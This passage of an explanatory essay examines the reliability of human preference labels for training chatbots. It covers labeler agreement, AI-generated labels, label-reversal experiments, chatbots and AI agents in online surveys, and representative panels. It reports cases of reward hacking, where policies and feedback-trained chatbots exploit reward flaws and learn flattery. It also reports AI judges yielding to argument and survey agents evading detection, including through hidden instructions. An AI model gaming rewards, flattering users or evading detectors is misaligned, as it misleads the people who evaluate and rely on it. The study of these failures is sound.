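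Dropping disputed items also raises agreement. Suppose two labelers agree on 75 of 100 pairs, and the project deletes 15 of the 25 pairs on which they disagree. They now agree on 75 of 85, or 88%, though neither has changed an answer. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a very high corrected agreement of 0.89, on a version of the scale that treats a near miss as less serious than a reversal. It attributes this to recruiting strictly, removing weak labelers, and deleting outlying labels and samples with high disagreement.

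*Diverging Preferences* (2024) measured agreement on the same scale and found 0.39 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the NVIDIA series, and 0.27 for another dataset. HelpSteer3's labelers may be better, but the reported figures don't separate any improvement from the effect of deleting disagreements. Those deletions could also remove pairs on which careful people have different preferences.

Stiennon and colleagues put a lot of effort into agreement with their labelers, but further filtering didn't help. Leaving out the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve the reward model. Leaving out labels that workers had marked with low confidence made the model worse, even though those labels were less useful than the others.

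The paper doesn't explain why, but a calculation suggests a reason. When labels with independent errors all count equally, a weaker labeler's answers improve the average as long as her margin over guessing is more than half that of the others. When the others are right 80% of the time, for example, she helps if she is right more than 65% of the time. The researchers had already dismissed their worst performers, so most of those who remained were probably above that threshold. Filtering also leaves less training data. In their tests, doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so a filter that discards half the labels has to raise accuracy by about that much to make up for the loss.

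### Letting the same labelers judge the result

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who trained it. Training rewards the model for whatever these labelers prefer, including their quirks. If they skim and like copied sentences, the model learns to copy, and they then prefer its summaries in the evaluation. This result shows that the training worked, but it doesn't establish that the summaries are good.

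New labels do reveal when a policy is exploiting errors in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies, each optimized more strongly for an early reward model's scores. Labelers liked the summaries better at first, but with further optimization their actual preference fell while the predicted preference kept rising, until the reward model gave higher scores to summaries people disliked. The labelers could expose this because they didn't share the reward model's mistakes, but they can't expose their own mistakes in the same way.

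Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their results held for a second group of labelers, who had produced no training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. The researchers also divided the training labelers into five groups and tested how well reward models predicted the choices of a group left out of training. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training data, so training on a group's own choices improved accuracy by only about three percentage points.

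This is good evidence that the model hadn't just learned the tastes of a few individuals. It is much weaker evidence against errors that all the labelers shared, since the second group came from the same vendors. If people hired this way tend to mistake a confident tone for knowledge, both groups will reward that tone. A better test for shared errors would use evaluators with more time, a search engine or relevant expertise.

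The 2019 team also routinely judged outputs themselves, because they trusted themselves to do the task honestly, but they were uneasy about publishing the results. The one exception was a count of how many summaries contained only statements that the source supported. Anyone can check this count against the source texts. For Reddit posts, 26 of the copying model's 30 summaries passed, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries.

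### Experts, vendors and AI labels in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, human labelers were doing more specialized work. A general labeler can say which of two programs is explained more clearly, but may not notice that one of them crashes. NVIDIA used specialists for more than half of the 40,476 samples in *HelpSteer3-Preference*: 22% of all samples concern code in 14 programming languages, 20% are in languages other than English, and 12% concern science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

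Developers buy much of this work from vendors. Lambert writes that buyers must book labelers for mathematics and coding weeks in advance, and that vendors schedule their workforces much as AI laboratories schedule their computer clusters. Some vendors delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Default contracts often prohibit buyers from releasing what they make with the data, which is one reason outsiders see so little of it.

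A buyer needs labels on outputs from its own current model family, so it can't stockpile comparisons. If a project falls behind schedule, labelers may spend the last weeks of the contract judging a model the team has little confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of labels are probably never used in a final model. Companies now also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks that are difficult for the best models.

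AI models supply many of the comparisons, but the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, according to Lambert. One open project, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), describes its mixture in detail. The researchers started with a pool of 40 million comparisons and trained reward models on 26 million of them. People labeled only a small part, called "gold", and AI models produced a larger set of "silver" labels.

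The human labelers had to use a search engine to check facts, and for code they had an AI model run the program and check the result. They could consult other AI models but not leave the decision to them. Liu and colleagues still call this human annotation because a person makes the final choice. Such a label is probably more accurate than one from an unaided person, but when the labeler and the AI model agree, we can't tell from the label whether the model influenced the labeler or the labeler influenced the model.

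The researchers added silver labels over eight rounds. In each round, they trained a reward model on silver labels and tested it on gold ones. For every gold comparison the model got wrong, they looked for up to eight similar unlabeled comparisons. If it was right but only 60% sure, they looked for four, and if 90% sure, one. Several AI models then labeled the new comparisons after seeing similar examples with human answers. The first stage produced about a million comparisons this way. In the second stage, AI models and the trained reward models checked tens of millions more without human labeling.

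Reward models trained on the resulting data did better than earlier open ones. The best earlier model listed averaged 73.8 on seven benchmarks, while a much smaller Skywork model averaged 79.3. Liu and colleagues also report that both the human labels and the rules for labeling contributed to the gain. The method directs human effort to the reward model's weak points, which is a sensible use of expensive labels. But the gold labels serve both as examples for the AI labelers and as the test of the reward model. If human labelers share a mistake, the AI labelers may copy it, and the reward model will then score well for learning it.

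Agreement figures can look better for AI labelers than for people. In *TaP* (2025), which compared labels on 300 prompts, people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time and AI models more than 90%. With two options, those rates are about 0.6 and 0.8 when corrected for chance. The highest agreement between a person and a model was 90.33%, which the researchers take as a sign that AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. This figure is evidence that the models predict people's choices well on this kind of prompt. Agreement among the models is less informative, because the nine AI judges described earlier made many of the same errors.

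## Whether remote answers are attentive, stable and human

When researchers buy labels online, the clicks they receive don't show whether a labeler read both answers, would make the same choice tomorrow, or let a chatbot choose. Several recent studies have examined these questions, mostly with people taking online surveys rather than professional labelers.

### Defending an answer they had rejected

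Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person picked the better answer in 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's 2022 data and wrote a reason for 10 of the choices. In four of those 10 cases, the page for writing the reason showed only the answer the person had just rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one".

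Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant compared two answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star and picked the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer instead, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Only 42 of the 200 written reasons drew on the substituted answer like this. Another 69 fit the answer the person had originally chosen, and 71 were too vague to match to either ("Good response. I like it"). People who gave reasons for their original choice may have remembered it and not reread the page. Nine people who had never objected also described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. So the 91% includes people who kept quiet, or who still knew what they preferred.

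The software recorded each person's real choice before the swap, so the 91% is not an error rate for labels. The result matters more for two safeguards that projects add to labeling. A plausible written reason doesn't show that the labeler had it in mind when she clicked, and a page that asks her to confirm her choice would probably catch few slips. Wu notes that professional labeling tools often keep both answers on the screen, which might help people notice a swap.

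Wu concludes that labelers partly construct their preferences while answering. That may be true, but no participant judged the same pair twice, which would have tested it more directly. Participants agreed with Anthropic's original labels on only 56% of pairs, or 0.12 after correcting for chance, but the original workers had an advantage because they wrote the prompts.

Wu tested neither authors nor in-person participants, so the experiment can't show whether the effect is specific to remote work. An older experiment suggests that it also occurs in person. People choosing between photographs of faces, with the experimenter sitting across the table, missed 87% of similar swaps. Authors might do better because they have firmer ideas about what a good answer looks like.

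AI judges had a different weakness, which was giving in to argument. When Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the other answer, nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. But the models still had their earlier choice in the conversation, usually with their reasons, while people had to rely on memory. When Wu removed the reasons, four of the 15 accepted the false claim significantly more often. When Wu argued for the other answer, the median model gave in 91% of the time. This matters if a reviewer discusses labels with an AI judge, but less in ordinary labeling, where nobody argues with it.

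### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To see how unreliable labels affect training, Wu randomly reversed some of the 160,800 labels in Anthropic's data and trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data. The reward margin is the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in test pairs. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the margin of a model with 86 million parameters. Halving the margin of a model with 2 billion parameters required reversing 33%.

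Accuracy changed much less. The small model chose the preferred answer 0.9 percentage points less often when Wu reversed 10% of the labels, 2.5 points at 20%, and 4.5 points at 30%. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss these drops.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why reversed labels can shrink the gap between two answers' scores without changing accuracy. In the earlier pair of answers about the sky, labelers prefer the good answer 88% of the time and its score is 2 points higher. If someone reverses 16% of the labels at random, the good answer wins 76% of the time and the fitted gap shrinks to 1.1. With 33% reversed, it wins 63% of the time and the gap is 0.5. In both cases the good answer still has the higher score, which is all that accuracy measures.

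A halved margin therefore does little harm by itself. If a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several answers, halving every score doesn't change the choice. In policy training, it has the same effect as doubling the penalty weight, which the developer can undo. The harm comes when the order of the answers changes. With 10% of labels reversed, the small model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so the changes for the worse only slightly outnumbered those for the better.

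Wu also generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the answer each reward model scored highest, and rescored those answers with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. The models trained on reversed labels still gave their top answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew, as must happen when the maximum is taken over a larger set. Wu warns that accuracy figures would hide this failure. That is a fair warning when a moderate share of labels is reversed, but when half are reversed, accuracy falls to chance and would reveal the failure.

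Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, and did much more harm than reversing the 30% with the largest margins. One would expect the opposite, because a reversed label on an obvious pair contradicts the other labels more strongly. The result needs repeating, but if it holds up, mistakes on close calls do much more harm than they seem to.

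The original labels also contained errors. Wu estimates that 10–15% were wrong, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and workers. That estimate looks too low. If researchers and workers erred independently and equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 24% of the time. Reversing 16% of the labels would then raise the total error rate to about 33%. Wu's thresholds therefore apply to errors added to this dataset, not to the total error a project can tolerate.

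None of these tests covered mistakes that labelers share, such as favoring longer answers. A reward model can learn a shared mistake with a wide margin and still score high accuracy on test labels that contain the same mistake, so neither margin nor accuracy would reveal it.

### Rating the same thing twice

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes retesting labelers and also looks for repeated ratings in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

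The researchers found 136 cases, 20% of the pairs they examined, in which one person's ratings for near-identical prompts differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of the 136 involved essentially the same reply, and different replies can deserve different ratings. In 44 cases the prompt, reply and model were all identical. They judged that 25 of these 44 reflected no real preference, usually because the exchange was too trivial for anyone to have one. Some of these people may only have been unsure what score to give an adequate greeting, a problem that doesn't arise when they choose between two replies.

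In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Three pairs of requests each asked for one thing in two different wordings, and in 17% of cases a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

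For the reactor pair, the average rating also fell from 80 to 65, so the second wording seemed milder to people in general. Adding labelers wouldn't remove that effect. For the other two pairs, the averages were almost equal, although 22% of people gave very different ratings to two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app. Those differences look more like instability in individuals' ratings, which averaging reduces.

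### Does removing inconsistent labelers clean the data?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this result they used neither repeated nor reworded requests. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each labeler and theme

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the labeler's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for random prompts the labeler rated}}$$

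A ratio near 1 means that the labeler's ratings of privacy requests, for example, vary as much as her ratings of requests in general. The researchers take this as a sign of weak or missing preferences. But privacy requests range from trivial to dangerous. A labeler who rates five of them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may be reading carefully, and she will get a higher ratio than an otherwise similar labeler who rates all five 80.

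Labelers with high ratios were also more permissive. The more consistent half, those with low ratios, rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers infer that unstable judgment makes labelers more lenient. But the ratio might produce part of this pattern, because someone who rates everything within a harmful theme near 100 and everything else low gets both a low ratio and a high average for harm.

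The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers simulated votes by groups of five labelers and called a request harmful if most of the group rated it above 50. In the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the labelers could vote, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half could. If the dataset has 150 prompts, the 17 changes equal about 11% of them and the two counts together equal 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two simulations. Removing any half of the labelers would change some borderline verdicts, so a random half would make a useful comparison.

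Removing these labelers could clean the data if they weren't reading, but it could also exclude people who think fewer requests are harmful. Race, age, income and politics barely predicted the ratio, so the filter wouldn't exclude an obvious demographic group, but it would still exclude a point of view. A chatbot trained on the remaining labels would probably refuse more requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

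The retests described earlier would separate labelers who are consistently permissive from those whose ratings keep changing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, or 15 to 20 per labeler, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Suppose a labeler sees 20 repeated comparisons and has to give the same answer on at least 14. Someone who clicks at random passes 6% of the time, and someone who normally repeats 80% of her choices fails 9% of the time. The test can therefore identify labelers who aren't trying, but not rank the rest by consistency.

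### Careless people, chatbots and agents

Poor answers can come from a person who clicks without reading, a person who pastes the question into a chatbot, or an AI agent that completes the task alone. Researchers have often called all of these "bots". Careless clicks are partly random and partly habitual, such as always choosing the left option. Chatbot answers resemble each other, so the same errors can appear in many of them.

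In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to people on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They recorded what participants copied and pasted, and asked them at the end whether they had used AI. They suspected chatbot use if someone admitted it, copied a long passage of the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, or pasted at least once per open question. At least one of these signs appeared in 8% of responses from Prolific and 84% of those from Mechanical Turk.

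Estimates of chatbot use vary widely with how strict the rule for detecting it is. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. In Xu and Malkin's study, 31% of people copied or pasted something, often for innocent reasons, so the 45% is best read as an upper limit on chatbot use.

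In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Prolific researcher Andrew Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 people from 10 platforms to measure how common AI agents were. They detected agents in 11–16% of Mechanical Turk responses and at most 1% of responses elsewhere. The detected responses were of poor quality, so they looked more like the work of older scripts than of modern AI. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents did.

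Prolific has an interest in that result. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the company funded the study, employed two of its authors and built the detector. In a pilot test, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, objects that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it.

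An independent study by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, supports part of the finding. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that agents often failed but people rarely failed. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one of the five, not significantly more than the 2.4% of in-person participants who did. The rate was 41% on Mechanical Turk and between 9% and 20% on the other five platforms.

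| | What counted | In person | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious pasting, or admitting AI use | Not tested | 8% of 50 | 84% of 49 |
| Gordon and colleagues | Signs of an automated respondent | Not tested | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five AI tests | 2.4% of 211 | 6% of 200 | 41% of 100 |

The Mechanical Turk figures conflict less than they seem to, because a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer is not an agent. Xu and Malkin believe that none of their participants used an agent. Zhang and colleagues' typing test flags some pasting, so a person using a chatbot could also fail it. The studies also ran at different times with different entry requirements. None of this affects labels collected before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, including those for Anthropic's first assistant. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk,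 the site stopped taking submissions on September 30, 2026, so these figures now matter mostly for judging existing data.

The flagged answers were also biased. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.5, compared with 1.0 for those who passed. Removing the flagged responses lowered Mechanical Turk's average from 2.3 to 1.2, close to the 0.9 average of the people tested in person.

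### Could agents become common?

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that answers surveys coherently and imitates human mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors. 404 Media reported in *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* that the agent evaded detection 99.8% of the time. This is strong evidence that an agent can pass standard checks, but it doesn't measure how many people use one to answer paid surveys.

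Leib Litman, a psychologist, compares such a test to taking money from a piggy bank instead of a bank vault. An agent on a real platform also needs an account, and ResearchDMR adds in a reply to Westwood that it must build up a credible history there. Litman thinks people are the larger problem, and summarizes the evidence in *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, published by the Association for Psychological Science. When Litman's team showed suspicious Mechanical Turk respondents pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% used the Indian English name ("brinjal"). The team also interviewed suspicious respondents by video, and found people trading worker accounts on Facebook.

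Litman co-founded CloudResearch, which sells access to survey participants, so he too has a financial interest. But the interviews are convincing evidence that many suspected bots were people, some with poor English. Litman's studies ran from 2018 to 2023, before capable agents were widely available, so they can't show how common agents are now. Gordon and colleagues' newer data support Litman's conclusion.

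The cost of running an AI agent gives some protection against automated answers. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and it passed every test it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while people took 8 minutes for $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are not reassured by this because AI keeps getting cheaper. The cost is even less reassuring for labeling, because specialist work can pay more than the agent's cost of about $17 per hour.

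### Which checks work

An attention check tests whether someone is reading. In a comparison task, it may be a planted pair with one obviously better answer. It catches people who click at random throughout, but misses many who do so only some of the time. If a labeler must get at least eight of 10 planted pairs right, someone who clicks at random on every pair has a 5% chance of passing. Someone who clicks at random on 30% of pairs, and judges the other planted pairs correctly, has an 82% chance. A capable chatbot passes easily because, as *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out, designers built these checks to catch inattention and misunderstanding.

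The style of answers to open questions can reveal chatbot use. When Xu and Malkin asked whom people would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 people. These patterns change with each new model. The suspected chatbot users took longer than other people, but not significantly, so speed doesn't help identify them.

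Typing records worked best in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Their software looked for text that appeared too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. It flagged every agent that ran without human help, except the one built with knowledge of the tests, and it flagged none of the people in the room. People at home may trigger more false alarms, for example by writing in another program and pasting the result. Researchers also have to tell participants that they are recording their typing.

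Blocking copy and paste helped less. Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27% of participants still used a chatbot. Useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation, replaced some of the pasting and made up 29% of responses. About 14% of participants seem to have disabled the software that enforced the block. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting and recording it. On Prolific, they asked people to promise not to use AI, and suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none. The drop could easily be chance, but asking takes almost no effort.

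Many researchers use the weaker methods of keeping out chatbot answers. In a survey of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era? (2026)* found that 44 had noticed responses from chatbots. Most of the 44 had expected them and taken precautions. About a third of those precautions involved disabling copy and paste, and a fifth involved adding a test to keep out bots.

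Pay is the least tested remedy, since none of these studies varied it for the same task on one platform. Justin Sulik, a cognitive scientist, blames part of the poor data on long, boring and badly paid surveys. But Xu and Malkin paid the same $1.25 on both platforms and found 8% suspected chatbot use on one and 84% on the other, so pay can't explain that gap. Gordon and colleagues found that platforms with their own participants charged more per response but cost less per usable response.

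Identity checks make it harder to run hundreds of accounts. CloudResearch requires a government ID and a matching selfie for one of its services. The check confirms who opened an account but not who is using it now, which matters because Litman found a trade in accounts. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates supervised and identity-checked settings as lower risk, but cautions that nobody independent has tested the platforms' defenses against determined attackers. Tchernichovski and Jacoby add that strict checks may drive away undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reasons to avoid a registry. Losing them would be a serious problem for a project that wants the public's preferences, but less so for one that hires 40 contractors to apply its own guidelines.

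### From written answers to single clicks

Nearly all the evidence about chatbots and agents comes from surveys with typed answers. People often use a chatbot to avoid writing, but labelers don't have to write anything to compare two outputs. Consulting a chatbot about two short robot clips also takes longer than watching them. Survey rates therefore probably overstate chatbot use in quick comparisons. They could understate it for pairs of long proofs or programs, which a person may need an hour to check and a chatbot may check in a minute. The survey findings apply most directly when labelers also write, as Anthropic's workers did in their chats.

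Carelessness carries over more fully, because clicking carelessly takes even less effort than writing carelessly. The participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots got a multiple-choice comprehension question right only 67% of the time, compared with 91% for everyone else, although every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly. Apparently many of these participants had a chatbot write their text answers but answered the multiple-choice question themselves without reading. A labeler who worked this way would choose with little thought and still submit well-written reasons.

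Labelers who compare pairs by clicking leave no typing to analyze. Researchers can ask for a typed reason on some pairs, but this identifies suspicious workers, not wrong labels. Hidden instructions suit comparisons better. One of Zhang and colleagues' five effective tests used transparent text, which people can't see, to tell an AI to choose an unlikely option. This test works when the AI reads the page's text, but not when a labeler retypes the question or describes it to a chatbot.

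Repeating pairs won't catch a labeler who uses a chatbot that always gives the same answer. Comparing her choices with those of popular chatbots might, but good labelers and good chatbots often agree because both are right. The most informative pairs are ones on which a popular chatbot confidently picks the wrong answer. A labeler who makes the same mistake on many of them is probably either using that chatbot or being misled by the same features, and her labels need checking in either case.

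## Large panels and everyday users as sources of preferences

Forty contractors may be enough to apply a company's guidelines, but they are too few to show how preferences vary among the public. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that only one of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who gave demographic details was over 55. A group that makes up 10% of a panel would have four members in a panel of 40, but 150 in a panel of 1,500, enough for researchers to estimate the group's support for an answer to within about 8 percentage points.

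Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to study this variation. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) at Meta surveyed people in five countries and then collected a separate training dataset called Community Alignment.

| | PRISM | Meta's survey | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 15,000 | 3,603 |
| Countries | Born in 75, living in 38 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | The same five |
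| Recruited through | Prolific | The polling company YouGov | A data-labeling company |
| Task | Rate answers to their own prompts | Choose among four prepared answers to each of 20 prompts | Choose among four answers to set prompts and to their own |
| Size | 68,371 ratings in 8,011 conversations | About 300,000 choices | 233,319 choices |
| Matched to a target population | UK and US samples, on age, gender and ethnicity | Everyone, on age, gender, education and region, plus race in the US | A subset of 2,215, on age, gender and ethnicity |

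### PRISM

The researchers asked each PRISM participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted the participants' own views.

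People mostly agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether it should reflect their values, with ratings that averaged 54 and had a standard deviation of 26.

The models' ranking also depended on whom the researchers asked. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell four places among Americans, another fell seven among people born in Asia, and a third rose seven among people born in Africa. The American result is based on up to 338 people, but only 60 participants were from Asia, and 91 of the 118 from Africa were born in South Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings, so the Asian and African shifts may be partly due to chance.

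They also simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the US sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and measured how much the whole sample liked that model. Smaller groups more often picked a model that the whole sample liked less. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people made slightly better choices for the population on average, but worse ones for people who weren't white.

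When the most popular model in the US sample appeared alongside three others, people rated it highest 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but they still preferred another model more than half the time.

### Meta's survey and dataset

For the survey, Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. Most sets of answers to these prompts varied along one of two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from security to self-expression. Each set had an answer at each end, a balanced answer, and the default answer of Meta's Llama model.

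Preferences varied widely within every country, but the five countries' distributions were similar. The researchers suggest this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. Nationality may therefore be a poor guide to what someone wants from a chatbot, at least for ordinary requests. Age may matter more. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found that a model's rank differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, compared with 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups.

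Zhang and colleagues also report that the answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences. That figure probably overstates the gap between models and people. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which Americans made 61% of the time and Indians 35%. This leaves only about three choices per dimension from the average American. Someone who picked three times at random among the other answers would seem to lean one way or the other 74% of the time. The models' scores are averages over all the prompts, so they vary much less by chance. Real differences between people surely exist, and the researchers could measure them by checking whether a person's choices on half of the prompts predict her choices on the other half.

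The evidence that the models' answers are too similar is stronger. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. Asking the model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. This variety matters because even a large panel can't express a preference for an answer it isn't shown.

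To test whether this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge compare answers to PRISM's prompts and always prefer the more traditional one. They then trained a small Llama model on these preferences by direct preference optimization. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the trained model was more traditional than the untrained one in 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. With the deliberately varied answers, the figure was 81%. The same judge labeled the data and scored the result, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidate answers. It doesn't show how well the method works with people's messier preferences.

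The Community Alignment dataset uses varied answers of this kind. The median labeler made 67 choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same prompt. Labelers earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They completed ten training tasks, and the researchers removed more than 350 people who failed repeated checks.

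### How far each sample represents a population

PRISM's British and American samples come closest to a cross-section of the public, but they are small and imperfect. When Prolific can't fill the places set aside for a group, such as people over 65, it gives them to other groups. It also matches age, gender and ethnicity separately, so a sample can match on all three and still miss some combinations. The US sample, for example, had no Asian women aged 45 to 54. After Kirk and colleagues rebalanced the samples against census data, 243 people remained in the UK and 230 in the US, and some groups' shares were still off by up to about 7 percentage points.

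Outside those two countries, PRISM's sample is more varied than representative. Every eligible Prolific worker in Africa lived in South Africa, and 94% of the participants from the Middle East were from Israel. All participants had to be fluent in English. Of the 1,500 participants, 65% were white and 59% had a university degree.

Meta's survey is probably the most representative of whole countries, because it also matches on education and region. But YouGov's respondents are still people who signed up to take surveys online.

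The Community Alignment labelers are much less typical. In India, 69% were men, 74% were under 35, and 82% had completed a post-secondary degree. All labelers needed some English because the instructions were in English, and many people over 55 needed help with the software by video call. The researchers ran a second wave of recruitment to reach missing groups and then selected a balanced subset, but they couldn't balance it on education and warn against calling it fully representative. They based the subset's age targets on the users of generative AI in each country, which is reasonable for a company improving a chatbot, but as a result only 6% of the Indian subset is over 55.

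Matching can correct only for the traits that researchers match on. Of two people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, one who enjoys arguing with chatbots for money is more likely to be in the data than one who doesn't. Even a perfectly matched panel provides only evidence of public opinion, unless the developers have agreed to accept its decisions.

### Why a million responses can mislead

Suppose half of a chatbot's users prefer a flattering answer to a plain one, and those users are 1.5 times as likely as the rest to click on a feedback button. About 60% of the clicks will then favor the flattering answer. Increasing the number of clicks from 1,000 to a million reduces the usual margin of error from 3 percentage points to 0.1, but the estimate is still 10 points too high. A random sample of 25 users would typically be off by about the same amount.

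Statisticians call this the big data paradox. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) gives the general rule for a close contest, in which $n$ people respond and make up a share $f$ of the population:

$$\frac{\text{actual error}}{\text{standard error}} \approx \sqrt{n} \cdot \frac{\rho\sqrt{(1-f)/f}}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2(1-f)/f}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between responding and holding the opinion in question, not the $\rho$ in the earlier formula for repeated labels from one person. If $\rho$ and $f$ stay the same, the ratio grows with the square root of $n$. In the flattery example, the error is about 6 standard errors with 1,000 clicks and about 200 with a million.

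Surveys about COVID-19 vaccines are a well-documented case of large samples giving biased results. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that two very large surveys were far more biased than a small traditional poll. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that a survey in India with about 25,000 responses a week was typically as accurate as a random sample of two people, while a survey about a tenth of that size was as accurate as a random sample of nine.

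Large biased samples still have uses. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the US study, argues that the criticized survey was designed to detect changes, such as a sudden rise in symptoms in one area. A steady bias largely cancels out in a comparison between this week and last week. A chatbot company can track complaints in the same way, as long as an update doesn't also change who complains.

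### What users know, and what their clicks leave out

Like Anthropic's workers, users of a deployed chatbot judge answers to their own questions. They also ask about things they need, so someone who wants help with her tax return may soon find out whether the advice worked. But users are not trained or paid as labelers, and they choose whether to give feedback.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving a commercial chatbot, describes the resulting biases. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, which rewarded flattery. The ratio of positive to negative clicks varied by activity, so a reward model could score well by recognizing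 romantic role-play or image requests and ignoring quality. Predicted user reactions generally ranked the developers' models in the same order as their ordinary reward model did. The developers still decided not to train directly on those predictions, and used them only as an extra score when choosing among candidate answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) did train a chatbot on such a signal, aiming to earn more "Love" reactions, and compared versions on at least a million prompts each. A moderate version received 9.7% more of these reactions than the original, and an aggressive one received 28% more. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone, and the aggressive version also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. With that many prompts, the increase in reactions is certainly real, but counting more reactions can't show whether the answers became more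 useful.

### Estimating a user's reliability

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. A company can't easily check these labels, because each prompt is new and nobody has prepared a gold label for it. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careful users:

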